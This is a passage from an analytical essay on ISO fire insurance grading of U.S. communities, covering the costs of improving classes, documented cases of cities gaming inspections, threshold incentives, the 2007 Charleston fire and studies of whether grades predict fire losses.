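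More recent purchases range from very cheap to very expensive. Artesia improved its class with a new station and a used fire truck. Beverly Hills built a $9 million station two years before it reached Class 1, bought a $449,000 ladder truck, and regularly upgraded its water mains and communications. In November 2026, voters in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, approved a $60 million bond for a training center and for work on six of the city's nine stations, according to FireRescue1's *Iowa FD to spend $60M on training center, station upgrades* (2026). Training facilities and well-placed stations earn points, but the $60 million should not all be counted as a response to the grade, because stations wear out and firefighters need somewhere to train regardless.

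Some improvements cost a city almost nothing. *How to Improve Your ISO Classification* (Straw, 2004) explained the grading schedule then in force to fire chiefs on behalf of ISO. Under that schedule, a department could earn up to 1.53 points for testing its pumps and up to 0.4 for listing its telephone numbers in the local directory. In the 1940s, the Tax Foundation recommended stricter rules on electrical wiring and explosives because a city could remove deficiency points by passing and enforcing them at little extra cost.

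In some places the first step is to ask for an inspection. North Carolina's Office of State Fire Marshal began offering help to Class 9 departments that had never had a full rating inspection, as it announced in *OSFM Launches Initiative to Support Fire Departments with ISO Ratings* (2025). Some of these departments may already provide better protection than their class suggests, in which case their residents have been paying more for insurance because no full inspection was done.

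Staffing is harder to improve because a city has to pay for it every year. Atlanta had been in Class 2 since 1974, and ISO had assessed it from past insurance claims without visiting the city. In late 2008, during a dispute over closing fire stations, firefighters and residents approached John Oxendine, the state insurance commissioner, who asked ISO for a full review. Claims Journal's *Atlanta Fire Department Faces Insurance Rating Amid Budget Cuts* (2009) mentions that Oxendine was planning to run for governor. ISO's preliminary finding was a worse grade, Class 4, which gave opponents of the cuts a financial argument against them. Atlanta had nine months to limit the downgrade, and Oxendine told it to hire more firefighters and prove that their training was adequate.

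### The cost of a few more points in Memphis

The Memphis Fire Department studied what it would take to recover lost training points. ISO had put the city in Class 2 in 2014, only just above Class 3. The department received 8.14 of 35 points on a subscale for training facilities and their use, according to *Mapping the Path for the Memphis Fire Department* by Beasley, who was its chief of training. The training center met ISO's requirements, but the department could not document any hands-on training there. It had given its firefighters 40 hours of instruction on the site, all in classrooms.

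Straw valued the whole training item at 3.15 points of a city's final score. At that rate, Memphis had about 0.7 points and was missing about 2.4. It was barely in Class 2 and needed almost 10 more points to reach Class 1, so full training credit would have closed about a quarter of the gap. Those points would have been more useful as protection against falling into Class 3.

The department's building planner estimated that building new training equipment would cost $15,000 in the first year and up to $65,000 in total. That is a small sum for a department with 58 stations, but it excludes the records software that Beasley recommended and the firefighters' time. ISO requires 18 hours of practical training a year, or 18,000 hours for every thousand firefighters. Crews also have to leave their districts to attend. Beasley's solution was to move some classroom hours online and use the time saved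 for practical exercises.

The benefits to the department were less clear. The head of its ISO task force saw no monetary gain for the department, but he expected better firefighting and more pride, and thought lower premiums might help the city attract companies. Beasley also surveyed fire officers elsewhere through an online forum. Of 85 respondents, 68 percent thought the money they spent on meeting ISO's training standard was justified, but several said their departments did not value the rating.

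A company that deploys AI could have this problem on a smaller scale. The team that gives up time for shutdown drills may never see the insurance premium, which another department pays.

### Who pays and who saves

The costs and savings can be set side by side for one city in East Tennessee, with just over 4,000 people and a Class 9 rating. MTAS's *Savings from Improved Fire Services*, published by Tennessee's Municipal Technical Advisory Service, puts the cost of reaching Class 5 at $1,220,123. The water system accounted for 57 percent of that. MTAS expected the yearly premium on a $100,000 house to drop from $806 to $508, and the city could spread its costs by borrowing:

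| Per year | Each household | All 1,477 homes |
|---|---|---|
| Expected saving on premiums | $298 | $440,146 |
| Payment for the improvements | $100 | $147,700 |
| Net gain | $198 | $292,446 |

Payments of $147,700 a year would repay the full cost in about ten years at 4 percent interest, so the plan looks affordable. A household would break even with only a third of the expected discount. But these figures are projections, not measured savings, and they assume that every home is insured for the same amount and that every insurer gives the full discount. The $100 also seems to cover only the debt, not the maintenance that new hydrants and trucks will need for as long as the city wants to keep its class.

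The averages also don't show that some taxpayers pay for the improvements and get no discount. These include homeowners without insurance and those whose insurer ignores the class. The engineer in Hamilton complained in 1928 that house owners were paying through their water charges to protect valuable shops and stock. Homeowners could make a similar complaint where home premiums stop falling around Class 6. If their city borrowed to get from Class 5 to Class 3, they would help repay the loan, but businesses would get nearly all the discounts.

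Adding up such savings for a whole state is more questionable. MTAS also cites a working group appointed by the governor of Arkansas, which estimated in 2000 that bringing 839 rural fire departments up to Class 7 would cost $150 million over ten years and save homeowners more than $100 million every year. But premiums still have to cover losses, so if fires cost insurers as much as before, discounts in the improved districts will lead to higher rates elsewhere or a higher base rate for everyone. Texas acknowledged this when it adopted ISO's classes in 1998, and designed the change so that increases in some places would offset decreases in others. A state therefore gains only if better protection reduces losses or the cost of insuring them, even though a single town can gain by moving up relative to its neighbors.

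### Did grading cause the investment?

ISO has long said that its grades give communities a powerful incentive to improve. In a survey of 501 fire officials that ISO (2001) publicized, 92 percent said the effect on their community's grade was somewhat or very important when they planned, budgeted for or justified changes in fire protection. ISO added that more than half of the communities it regraded had improved.

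Both figures are weaker evidence than they seem. A fire chief who wants a new engine will naturally mention the insurance class when asking the council for money, and might have asked for it anyway. Many of the communities that ISO regrades also requested the inspection because they had just made improvements, so we should expect a high success rate.

The Tax Foundation's guide is more persuasive because it called the schedule "a strong influence" on the efficiency of fire departments even though it was written for citizens who wanted to cut spending. It advised them to look for savings that would not worsen the city's class. It said cities should never employ more firefighters than the schedule required and should resist eight-hour shifts, which would raise staff costs by about half without improving the grade. If councils followed this advice, the schedule limited spending in some cities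 while encouraging it in others.

The average fire insurance rate also fell by 37 percent, from $1.07 in 1914 to $0.67 in 1939 (presumably for each $100 of cover), but it is hard to credit the NBFU's grades with the decline. Buildings and firefighting equipment changed over the same 25 years. Motor engines replaced horses, for example, and the schedule came to allow stations in business districts to cover a radius of three-quarters of a mile instead of half a mile. In most states, insurers set rates by starting from the fire losses of the whole state and then adjusting for each city's grade. A better grade therefore lowered a city's rate relative to others, but the average could fall substantially only if losses, expenses or profits fell too. The Tax Foundation found "little or no relationship" between cities' grades and their fire losses.

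The timing of the investment raises doubts as well. *Water, Water, Everywhere* (Cutler and Miller, 2005) dates the boom in American waterworks from 1890 through the 1920s and attributes it mainly to the development of local public finance. Much of it came before the 1916 schedule. According to the Museum of the City of San Francisco, the city's voters approved $5.2 million for a separate high-pressure water system after the 1906 fire, when the fire department could not find enough water even for its steam engines' boilers. That shortage was obvious without a grade. But insurers already had ways of classifying towns before 1916, and Walling noted that the national schedule gave practically the same results in Iowa as the one it replaced. Some of the earlier investment may therefore have been a response to earlier grades.

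*Congested Public Goods* (Brueckner, 1981) used ISO classes to measure fire protection in 100 cities with more than 30,000 people in Illinois, Indiana, Michigan and Wisconsin. Cities that spent more on firefighting and water had better classes, after adjusting for population, wages and crowded housing. With spending held constant, a city with a 1 percent larger population had about 0.24 percent less protection.

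Brueckner studied how much a fire department's protection is diluted when more people share it. His equation treats a city's class as a result of its spending, and he set aside the possibility that the class also affects spending. The correlation would look the same whether a city spent more to get a better class or spent more for other reasons and got a better class as a result. His spending figures are from 1972 and his classes from 1978, which is the wrong order for testing whether a poor grade made a city spend more.

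The available evidence supports a modest version of ISO's claim. Grades gave officials a financial argument for projects and probably affected which projects they chose, especially where a city was close to the boundary between two classes or could move out of Class 9 or 10. How much cities would have spent without grades is unknown.

Texas offers a better way to measure the effect of grades. Until 1998, many homes in poorly protected communities could get insurance rates based on the fire defenses of a better-protected city up to five miles away, so those communities had little to gain from improving their own fire departments. Texas then ended this rule and capped the resulting changes in homeowners' rates for two years to give communities time to improve. Some later received classes as good as 4, but they may already have had good fire departments. Comparing their fire protection spending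 before and after 1998 with that of similar towns that had never used the rule would help separate the effect of the grade from other reasons for spending.

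## How have fire grades been gamed?

A city games its grade when it gains points without gaining the protection they are supposed to represent. The crudest way is to show the inspector false evidence. A city can also buy equipment it doesn't need, look for the cheapest points that will move it into a better class, or let its fire protection decline after the inspector leaves. Only false evidence is fraud, and because the other methods can be within the rules and an unneeded purchase may even help a little, it is often hard to tell gaming a grade from responding to it.

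### False evidence

Firehouse's *Hooks, Ladders & Deception* (2004), which carries a local television station's investigation, describes an ISO inspection in Brooklyn Park, Minnesota, in March 2002. A firefighter there later said that he and a deputy chief had borrowed nozzles and other gear from four neighboring departments before the inspection because that was cheaper than buying it. Crews put some of the gear on a truck that had been out of service for months. During the inspection, they moved equipment the inspector had already seen to the next station so that he would count it twice. When a house fire interrupted one of these moves, the chief kept the inspector occupied until the gear was in place. Brooklyn Park improved from Class 4 to Class 3 and sold the truck shortly afterward.

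The deputy chief admitted using borrowed equipment in the inspection. The chief of Maple Grove, which had lent equipment, admitted that his department had also borrowed equipment for an ISO visit and called it "an ethical blunder." Brooklyn Park's chief said he knew of at least three departments that had used borrowed gear but would not name them. In August 2004 prosecutors charged the Brooklyn Park chief with misconduct by a public official, a gross misdemeanor, according to Firehouse's *Brooklyn Park, Minnesota Fire Chief Charged With Misconduct* (2004). By then the improved class had stood for more than two years. ISO did not promise to review it until after the television report, according to Firehouse's *Minnesota Fire Department Investigated for Fraud*.

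A department can exaggerate its equipment by having borrowed gear in place on the day ISO inspects. Exaggerating staffing or training is harder because ISO looks at a whole year of each, so the department has to produce false documents.

Denver sent ISO training records that were wrong, though the department denied that anyone had falsified them. Early in 2009, ISO was trying to rate two neighboring communities whose fire service Denver had taken over, but it could not get training records for the stations that covered them. Its field representative warned that he could not validate the class of one community, Glendale, and that a change in class might disrupt property insurance there. After repeated requests, Denver sent a spreadsheet. Firehouse's *Denver Submitted False Training Records* (2009) reports that a television station found the same 61 lines of training in the records of 85 firefighters,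 who worked different shifts at different stations. These entries came to more than 13,000 hours, or about 150 per firefighter. The spreadsheet also listed some firefighters as having 30 to 40 hours of training in a single day.

Colorado's director of fire safety said the false entries in Denver's training records must have been deliberate. Denver's chief called them a mistake and insisted that his firefighters were adequately trained. The department sent ISO corrected records, but Insurance Journal (2009) noted that these still showed people training while on vacation or military leave.

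In the clearest allegation of false response records, state agents in North Carolina accused the chief of the Griffith Volunteer Fire Department of overstating how many firefighters answered calls between 2016 and 2021 to get a better rating, according to the North Carolina Department of Insurance's *Fire chief charged with falsifying fire incident reports* (2022). Inflated turnout could help a volunteer department a lot. ISO's schedule counts an on-call firefighter as a third of one on duty, so adding three invented names to every report would credit the department with one more on-duty firefighter.

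Two other North Carolina cases are less relevant. Agents accused the former chief of Denton of falsifying training records and rosters from 2021 to 2025, but the North Carolina Department of Insurance's *Former Denton fire chief charged with fraud, misusing town’s computers* (2025) gives no motive. Firehouse's *Ex-Denton, NC, Fire Chief Charged with Falsifying Records* (2025) adds only that a better insurance rating was the reported motive in similar cases elsewhere. The former chief of Tyro allegedly overstated his firefighters' training hours on a roster, but he sent it to the state firefighters' association, not to the body that grades departments, according to the North Carolina Department of Insurance's *Former Davidson County fire chief accused of falsifying department rosters* (2021). All three cases are accusations, not convictions.

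These are few cases for a system that covers more than 39,000 fire protection areas, and they don't show whether cheating is common or rare. In Minnesota and Colorado, reporters exposed the problem after ISO had accepted the equipment or received the records. The Brooklyn Park story came out partly because the department had fired a man who was willing to talk.

### Sixteen pike poles

The volunteer fire department in Bigfork, Montana, prepared hard for an ISO inspection in about 2007, hoping to lower residents' premiums. It was rated Class 6 downtown and Class 8 elsewhere. The downtown rating improved, but premiums did not fall. When the chief asked what else the department could do, ISO said to buy smooth-bore nozzles, which throw a solid stream, and 16 pike poles, which are long hooked tools for pulling down ceilings. American City & County's *ISO rating system comes under fire* reports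 that the chief considered the nozzles obsolete and the poles unnecessary in a small town.

The chief's insurance agent told him that residents would see lower premiums only if the department reached Class 2 or 3. The chief said this would take "a huge outlay of money for equipment that we would never use." He also complained that his crews trained for car wrecks, medical calls and helicopter landings, none of which earned points. That complaint is weaker, because the grade is for fire insurance and handling a car wreck well doesn't protect buildings from fire.

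The Bigfork article shows pressure to buy for points, but it doesn't say that the chief bought anything, and it relies on the chief's account of ISO's advice. Brooklyn Park is a closer example of buying for points. The firefighter who described the borrowing said that the department had also bought some flashlights and tarps at a home-improvement store for the inspection, though it could presumably use the flashlights anyway.

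ISO has a partial remedy. A department can get credit for an item that is not on the list if it can show that the item serves a similar purpose, according to Paul Brooks, who chaired a commission that accredits fire departments and often works with ISO. Brooks thought departments should study their own risks, design the best response, and let the rating follow. Bigfork might have argued that its existing nozzles served a similar purpose to smooth-bore ones. The rule would have helped less with the pike poles, because a department that doesn't need 16 poles is unlikely to own a substitute for them.

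### Just enough points for the next class

In the 1940s the Tax Foundation told cities to list "all improvements which can be made at low cost" and compare these with the number of deficiency points the city had to remove to reach a better class. It said the opportunity was especially good if a city's classification "borders closely upon a better grading." The advice was legal and sensible, and it came from a group that wanted cities to spend less.

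Grading by class encourages this behavior because a city gets a reward only when it reaches the next class. Suppose moving up one class saves a city's policyholders $100,000 a year. For a city with 59 points, the one point it needs to move from Class 5 to Class 4 is worth $100,000 a year. A city with 51 points needs nine more, which average about $11,000 each, and it gets nothing for the first eight. Once either city reaches 60, more points are worth nothing unless it gets to 70. If insurers instead spread the discount evenly over the ten points between classes, each point would be worth $10,000 a year to either city, whatever its score.

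Chasing cheap points does harm when an item earns more points than its value at a fire justifies, because a city near a grade boundary will buy that item first. If points tracked losses closely, there would be little harm, since the cheapest points would also be the cheapest way to prevent damage.

The NBFU made the calculation somewhat harder because it would not predict precisely how a planned improvement would affect a city's class, and it set a new class only after a new survey. The Tax Foundation urged cities to press for some indication anyway, particularly before they spent money. Fire chiefs today have less need to ask, because the FSRS gives its weights and formulas, and anyone with the last survey's results can estimate how far a city is from the next class.

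There is plenty of advice on how a city can cross a boundary between fire insurance classes, but little data on how many cities follow it. Flood insurance is better documented. The federal National Flood Insurance Program gives discounts through its Community Rating System (CRS), which the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) describes as similar to fire insurance rating. FEMA's *Appendix F* (2020) explains that every community starts in Class 10, with no discount, and reaches better classes by earning points. According to a FEMA fact sheet, communities can earn points for 19 kinds of activity, and each better class takes another 5 percent off premiums in high-risk flood zones. The maximum discount is 45 percent. The lower classes are 500 points apart, as in the 1916 fire schedule.

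*Non-linear incentives, plan design, and flood mitigation* (Zahran, Brody and colleagues, 2010) examined the program because earlier research had found that rewards paid in steps can distort effort. Other researchers later compared communities just above the class thresholds with those just below. The two groups should be very similar if communities ignore the thresholds, but they differed in ways that suggest some communities aim for them. At the thresholds for smaller discounts, the communities most likely to respond strategically have lower property values, lower flood risk and more activities that consist of giving out information. At the thresholds for larger discounts, they have higher property values. This evidence is indirect because it compares the kinds of communities on either side of a threshold rather than counting how many are just above it. Still, it is a little worrying that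 the communities most likely to aim for the smaller discounts have less flooding to prevent.

A critic quoted by Insurance Journal (2023) complained that many requirements for the lower discounts do nothing to reduce flood risk. One example was points for advertising the need to buy flood insurance. Advertising may well help residents who would otherwise be uninsured, but it doesn't protect their houses from flooding.

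Damage figures partly support the critic. Gourevitch and Pinter (2022) cite research on Mississippi and Alabama in which the program reduced flood damage by about 6 percent in Class 5 communities and had no effect in Classes 6 to 9. We would expect this if communities reached the first few classes mostly with points that were easy to earn. But they also cite a study that found reductions of more than 40 percent, so the size of the benefit is far from certain.

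### After the inspector leaves

Each class of the FSRS covers ten points, so a city has a reason to raise its score to the next class but can also let it fall within its current one. A city with 69 points can lose nine of them and stay in Class 4. Even a larger loss costs its policyholders nothing until ISO finds out.

When American City & County described the Bigfork case, ISO had no mandatory deadline for reevaluating a community and relied partly on fire departments to report changes that might affect their class. Charleston, South Carolina, had gone nine years without a new survey. ISO was then considering a limit on how long a department could hold Class 1.

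Asking departments to report changes works much better for improvements than for declines. The Tax Foundation advised cities to request a new survey as soon as their improvements were large enough to change their class. No adviser would tell a city to request one after closing a station. If improvements and declines are equally common, improvements will show up in the classes sooner, and the classes as a whole will overstate the quality of fire protection.

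ISO had set Atlanta's old Class 2 grade without a visit, so the city may never have earned it under the full schedule. Its preliminary drop to Class 4 therefore doesn't necessarily mean that its fire protection had worsened. There is also no sign that Atlanta let its fire department decline because it knew that ISO was not looking. The documented cases show grades becoming outdated, which is easier to establish than a deliberate decision to exploit outdated grades.

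Fire departments can miss some requirements without immediate penalty, even where a state runs the inspections. North Carolina requires fire chiefs to take a course every five years. Its Office of State Fire Marshal tells departments that it will not revoke their rating if the chief misses the course, but that the chief must complete it before the next inspection.

ISO representatives also carry out the flood program's visits, but on a firmer timetable. According to the Arizona Department of Water Resources' *Community Rating System*, communities in Class 5 or better get a verification visit in the third year, and those in Class 6 or below in the fifth. Between visits, each community itself certifies that it is still doing what earned its class. A community that has stopped might therefore keep its discount for several years, but not indefinitely.

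The fire schedule has some protection against a brief show of effort. Because ISO averages staffing over a year, a city cannot improve its score much by filling every truck on the day of the inspection. A department that skips its pump tests for several years loses points even if it tests every pump the week before the inspection. These rules only work if ISO knows what happened between inspections, and for that it depends on the department's own records.

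### Credit for paperwork

To get full credit for an item under the FSRS, a community must produce complete records for it. With partial records it can get at most 75 percent of the credit, and with no records it gets none. ISO allows exceptions only where the schedule specifically provides for them.

For training, which is worth 9 points, the rule could work out as follows:

| Department | Training done | Records | Training points |
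|---|---|---|---|
| A | All of it | Complete | 9 |
| B | All of it | Partial | 6.75 at most |
| C | All of it | None | 0 |
| D | None | Complete but false, and undetected | 9 |

Departments A, B and C are equally good at fighting fires. An inspector who sees only the files would rate D the same as A and well above C. Department C could gain 9 points without further training, just by writing down what it already does. This would make its grade more accurate without making its residents safer.

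Graham (2026) warns that as far as ISO is concerned, "undocumented training didn't happen." The article, *Are you capturing training correctly for ISO purposes?*, was sponsored by Lexipol, a company that sells to fire departments.

ISO reasonably defends the rule on the grounds that departments need the same data to learn what works. Inspectors also can't watch a year of drills, so without records they would have to take the chief's word. But ISO acknowledges that no single system captures everything it asks for. Larger departments may keep dispatch, inventory and training data in separate databases, and some add automated reports designed for ISO. Some small rural departments still use paper and don't expect to change. Two departments that train equally well could therefore get different scores because one has better software or someone with time to file the records.

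The flood program seems to have a similar bias. Nelson, a researcher who interviewed officials in Rhode Island, told Scientific American that planning capacity did the most to determine whether a town took part, and that a town with only one planner would not be in the program. Nelson also found that member communities were no more likely than others to take steps such as acquiring open space to absorb floodwater.

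On-site checks can catch some of what records miss, but ISO has to schedule a full survey with the fire chief, the water department and the communications center, which gives a fire department time to borrow equipment. An inspector could defeat the trick used in Brooklyn Park by noting serial numbers or by returning to one station unannounced.

False training logs require a different check, a comparison with records that someone else keeps for another purpose. The television station in Denver compared training entries with sick leave and vacation records. Denver's chief responded by restricting access to the training database and ordering regular audits. A volunteer department is harder to check this way because it has no payroll and often no record of who was away.

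## Did fire grades measure the right things?

Insurers use the FSRS to price property insurance, so it covers only part of what a fire department does. ISO's *Scope of the PPC Evaluation* states that the company evaluates "only features related to reducing property losses from fire" and acknowledges that fighting fires may be a small part of a department's responsibilities. The Charleston Fire Department in South Carolina responded to 23,057 incidents in 2016. Rescue and medical calls made up 55 percent of them, and 699, or 3 percent, were fires of any kind.

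The narrow scope suits property insurers, but the class is misleading when people treat it as a rating of the whole department. ISO warns communities against this. In *ISO Explanation Letter*, Shubert told one fire district that the class was not for making "loss prevention or life safety recommendations."

### Charleston's Class 1 and the 2007 fire

When Russell Thomas became Charleston's fire chief in 1992, the city had been in Class 3 since 1939. He set out to reach Class 1. The city replaced much of its fleet, and the water utility reworked the parts of its system that fell short of ISO's requirements. The city reached Class 2 by December 1995 and Class 1 on June 1, 1998, according to Fire Engineering's *Charleston (SC) Fire Department receives Class 1 ISO certification*. Only 25 departments in the country had reached Class 1 before, none of them in South Carolina. The city advertised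 the rating on its fire trucks and on firefighters' badges.

On June 18, 2007, a fire at the Sofa Super Store killed nine Charleston firefighters. NIST's *Charleston SC Furniture Store* (2011), which summarizes a federal technical study, describes the fire spreading extremely quickly from the rear of the main showroom to the front, then into the showrooms on either side. The next day, the city noted in a press release that it had the highest fire rating available, according to the Charleston City Paper. ISO had not resurveyed the city since 1998.

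The city appointed a team of outside experts to review the department. Routley, Chiaramonte and colleagues (2007), in *Post Incident Assessment and Review Team Phase 1 Report*, found weaknesses in several areas:

- **Staffing.** The department assigned four people to each crew but had nobody to fill in for absences. Ladder trucks sometimes ran with only two people or went out of service.
- **Hoses.** The team gave the highest equipment priority to buying large-diameter supply hose, and suggested wider hoses for attacking fires.
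- **Breathing equipment.** Firefighters used several different models. The team wanted a single standard model and a policy of keeping all air cylinders full.
- **Training.** Crews needed training in commanding a fire scene, keeping track of who was inside a building and rescuing trapped firefighters.
- **Inspections.** The city did not periodically inspect existing buildings for fire hazards, and neither state nor local law required it to.

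The team's second report, *Firefighter Fatality Investigative Report* (Routley, Chiaramonte and colleagues, 2008), reconstructs the fire itself. Crews started with an offensive strategy, fighting the fire from inside, at about 7:11 p.m. They switched to a defensive strategy only after 7:38, when firefighters inside were already in distress. The team identified problems including poor coordination, delays in getting water into the hoses, and too few people on the crews and in the initial response.

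### What the class missed

The grade's narrow scope explains some of this. ISO does not grade firefighters' safety, so a city can keep its class even if its breathing equipment is mismatched. In 1998 the schedule had no points for fire prevention, so Charleston lost no points for leaving its older buildings uninspected. The schedule now has points for prevention, but they are a bonus, and a city can reach Class 1 without them. A city that earned neither of the 2 points for operating procedures would lose at most 2.8 points, including the deduction for divergence, and could still be in Class 1.

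But scope doesn't explain everything, because ISO does grade hoses, training and staffing. Charleston may have been weak in these areas in 1998 and made up for it in others. Under today's formulas, a city with full marks for water and communications can miss about 7 of its 50 fire department points and stay in Class 1, even without bonus points. Or the department may have declined after 1998, or failed to keep up as other departments improved, without ISO grading it again. Nobody can now tell how much each of these contributed.

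ISO responded by arranging a new survey. Mike Waters, an ISO vice president, told American City & County that the company had contacted Charleston and would return as soon as it could coordinate with the fire chief, the water department and the communications center. Rick Vance, an ISO manager, told the Charleston City Paper that ISO would consider the review team's findings but would make no decision before its own visit. He also said ISO makes no recommendations about how a city promotes its rating.

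A spokesman for the review team partly supported ISO, saying that the rating evaluates a city's fire protection and is "not necessarily a measure of the fire department." Richard Duffy of the firefighters' union said the rating gave residents a false sense of security. Both could be right, since a city can mislead its residents with a grade that is accurate for insurance. An AI deployer could likewise mislead customers by advertising a top protection grade that covered only the losses its insurer would pay for.

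The new survey lowered Charleston's rating from 1/9 to 3/9, where the second number is for buildings too far from a hydrant. In an email printed in Firehouse's *Charleston's ISO Rating Slips*, Thomas Carr, chief since 2008, told firefighters that the result contained no particular surprises. The department began removing "Class 1" from its trucks, uniforms and business cards. It had by then acted on many of the recommendations the review team made after the fire, so its protection on the night of the fire may have been no better than Class 3, although ISO didn't measure it at the time.

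Charleston returned to Class 1 in May 2015. Three months later it earned a separate accreditation, which includes a self-assessment and an evaluation by other fire professionals. The department had about 360 authorized positions in 2016, compared with 212 employees in 1998. It may therefore have been much stronger when it earned its second Class 1 rating than when it earned its first.

The fire doesn't prove that ISO's classes are useless for pricing insurance. Routley and colleagues considered the store a risk that "exceeded the fire suppression capabilities of any fire department." A better department might have saved the nine firefighters and still lost the building. The team also concentrated on areas where it saw signs of trouble, so its first report is not a balanced assessment of the department. One fire also cannot show whether Charleston's property losses over the years were larger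 than an insurer should expect in Class 1, because that comparison requires loss data from many cities.

### Ten classes, two sets of statistics

Harold Stone took up this question in a 1934 study, *Fire Insurance Classification of Cities and Fire Losses*. Its subtitle, as listed in The Online Books Page's *More about Harold A. Stone*, refers to "the need for an improved measuring schedule for fire protection." The Tax Foundation cited Stone in the 1940s when it summarized critics' objections to the NBFU schedule. The critics said that a city got no credit for a record of low fire losses and only limited credit for prevention, and that the engineers ignored how well firefighters performed at fires and made no allowance for carelessness or arson.

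The Tax Foundation gave no figures for its conclusion that grades had "little or no relationship" to losses, so it is hard to know how much weight the conclusion deserves. But the Foundation's comparison with Europe makes it plausible. It wrote that American fire departments were "greatly superior" to European ones, yet American cities normally had worse fire losses. It blamed wooden buildings, carelessness, arson and too little prevention. If those causes also varied between American cities, they could easily hide the effect of a good fire department.

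Insurers of the time had little data for testing whether fire grades measured the right things. Around 1951, the actuary Longley-Cook explained in *Problems of Fire Insurance Rate Making* that the national statistics on premiums and losses divided properties by fire protection into only two groups, protected and unprotected. Insurers had set nearly all the differences between their rates by judgment, without statistical support. Longley-Cook thought about four classes of protection would be enough for homes.

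The statistics were no better in the mid-1960s, when McIntosh tried to work out rates for ten classes in *A Mathematical Approach to Fire Protection Classification Rates*. Classes 1 to 8 counted as protected, and Classes 9 and 10 as unprotected. The reported losses could show whether the protected group as a whole was paying too much, but not whether a Class 3 city deserved a lower rate than a Class 6 city.

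McIntosh also showed that a simple comparison between classes can mislead. In Louisiana, a commercial building in Class 9 was supposed to pay 5 percent less than an otherwise identical building in Class 10. Yet the average rate for commercial buildings was higher in Class 9, because the two classes contained different mixes of buildings and this difference outweighed the discount for fire protection. Comparing losses can mislead in the same way if well-protected cities also have more dangerous buildings.

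### Fire losses in Michigan

In 1996, VonSeggern, Feldmeier and colleagues published a much more detailed test, *Fire Protection Classifications for Homeowners Insurance*, which used Michigan insurance data to compare fire losses in each class. They first had to deal with the fact that a single homeowners premium covers fire, theft, liability and other losses, so no one can say exactly how much of it is for fire.

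Their solution was the fire partial loss ratio, which is fire losses divided by the total premium. A class with $300,000 in fire losses and $1 million in premiums has a ratio of 30 percent. They also recalculated the premiums as if every home were in the same territory and fire class, so that a higher ratio would mean larger fire losses. Otherwise, a discount for good fire protection would lower the premium and raise the ratio even if losses stayed the same.

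| Class | VonSeggern and colleagues' description | Fire losses as a share of adjusted premium |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Detroit, rated on its own losses | 54.5% |
| 3 | Protected | 38.0% |
| 4 | Protected | 24.4% |
| 5 | Protected | 21.3% |
| 6 | Protected | 27.9% |
| 7 | Less protected | 31.5% |
| 8 | Less protected | 41.8% |
| 9 | Less protected | 57.7% |
| 10 | Unprotected | 65.4% |

Losses rose at every step from Class 5 to Class 10, and the Class 10 ratio was about three times the Class 5 ratio. Insurers could clearly learn something from the grades about places with weak fire protection. Among the better classes, losses did not follow the order of the grades. Class 3 had a ratio 78 percent higher than Class 5's, and higher even than Class 7's.

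To turn these ratios into prices, VonSeggern and colleagues added the statewide ratio for all other losses, 45 percent, to each class's fire ratio. This kept a wave of thefts in one class from affecting the price of its fire protection. On these figures, a home in Class 10 should cost about 1.7 times as much to insure as a similar home in Class 5. Its expected fire losses are three times as large, but the premium also covers other losses.

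The results don't prove that Michigan's Class 3 fire departments were worse than its Class 5 departments. The ratio combines how often fires happen with how much damage they do, so a city with excellent firefighters could still have a high ratio because it has older houses or more arson. VonSeggern and colleagues don't give the number of claims in each class, so a few cities or a few bad years might explain the high figure in Class 3. They also altered the published ratios to protect proprietary data.

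Insurers, though, care more about the size of losses than about their cause. If Class 3 homes really did have larger fire losses than Class 5 homes, charging them less would be a mistake unless another part of the premium, such as the territory charge, made up the difference. The data are old and come from one state, but they fit the practice of insurers who stop giving homeowners discounts around Class 5 or 6.

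### ISO's evidence

ISO maintains that communities with better classes have smaller losses. Its *How prepared is your local fire department?* reports that fire losses per $1,000 of insured property are at least twice as high in communities with the worst classes as in those with the best, but gives no data or method. The claim is also compatible with the Michigan results, because losses can differ widely between the best and worst classes even if the classes in between are in the wrong order.

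Paul Brooks, the accreditation official who defended ISO in the Bigfork dispute, put the claim differently. He told American City & County that ISO could show that "the loss per premium dollar is significantly less in better-rated communities." This would be an odd point to cite in ISO's favor if he meant the premiums people actually pay. Insurers try to set prices so that losses per premium dollar are equal across classes, so smaller losses per dollar in better-rated communities would mean that their discounts were too small.

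ISO has published two more detailed studies, each covering almost 10 million exposures (units of insured property). Verisk's *The Distance Fallacy in Fire Protection* (2018) compares how well the fire class and the distance to the responding fire station predict losses. The analysts started with ISO's loss costs, without any adjustment for fire protection, and built one model using the class and another using distance. They then compared the predictions with actual losses in ten groups of equal size.

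Predictions from distance alone were as much as 18 percent too high or 30 percent too low. Predictions from the class were off by more than 10 percent in only one of the ten groups. By Verisk's measure, the class accounted for 97 percent of what the two factors could predict together, while distance accounted for 11 percent. Verisk divides the first figure by the second and concludes that the class is nine times more powerful.

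The second study, Verisk's *How Fire Station Type Factors into Evaluating Community Fire Protection* (2020), has a similar design but compares the class with the type of the responding station (paid or volunteer firefighters). The class captured all of the combined effect and station type captured 28 percent, so Verisk calls the class 3.58 times more predictive.

Both studies are useful to an insurer thinking of replacing the class with something simpler, but they don't answer the question that the Michigan data raise. A building's class already depends partly on its distance from a fire station and a hydrant. It also takes in water and the quality of the fire department, so it ought to do better than distance alone. It might do so just by separating protected buildings from unprotected ones, even if Classes 2 to 6 were in no particular order.

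Verisk, which sells the classes, also doesn't give the years or places of the losses, or say whether it tested the models on losses it hadn't used to build them. A more convincing study would compare adjacent classes and report the number of fires and the average damage separately. A fire department mainly affects the damage once a fire has started, so a test based on total losses may underrate the grade. ISO could also follow communities whose class changed. In 2015 it was regrading more than 3,000 communities a year, so it should have plenty of cases to check whether fires became less costly after a community improved.

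### Building codes and the $11 estimate

ISO grades building codes under a separate schedule, the Building Code Effectiveness Grading Schedule. MTAS's *ISO-Building Code Effectiveness Grading Schedule* explains the reasoning. Communities that enforce up-to-date codes should have less damage in hurricanes, earthquakes and other disasters, so insurers can charge them less. The prospect of lower insurance costs gives communities a reason to enforce their codes.

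MTAS predicts safer buildings and lower losses, which it calls "the anticipated upshot." To test this prediction, researchers could compare damage from a single storm in communities with different grades. They would have to account for the buildings' age, because a code adopted last year does little for houses built decades ago. They would also have to separate the effect of the codes from the effect of the grade, since some communities would enforce strict codes even without a grade.

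The $11-to-$1 estimate that Trout and colleagues cite is about the first of these effects. Suppose a city spends $1 million on adopting a new code and avoids $11 million in damage. Its fire crews, engines and water mains stay the same, and its fire class would hardly change, because the FSRS gives at most 2.2 points for fire prevention codes. The city would avoid the same damage whatever its class, even if no insurer had graded it.

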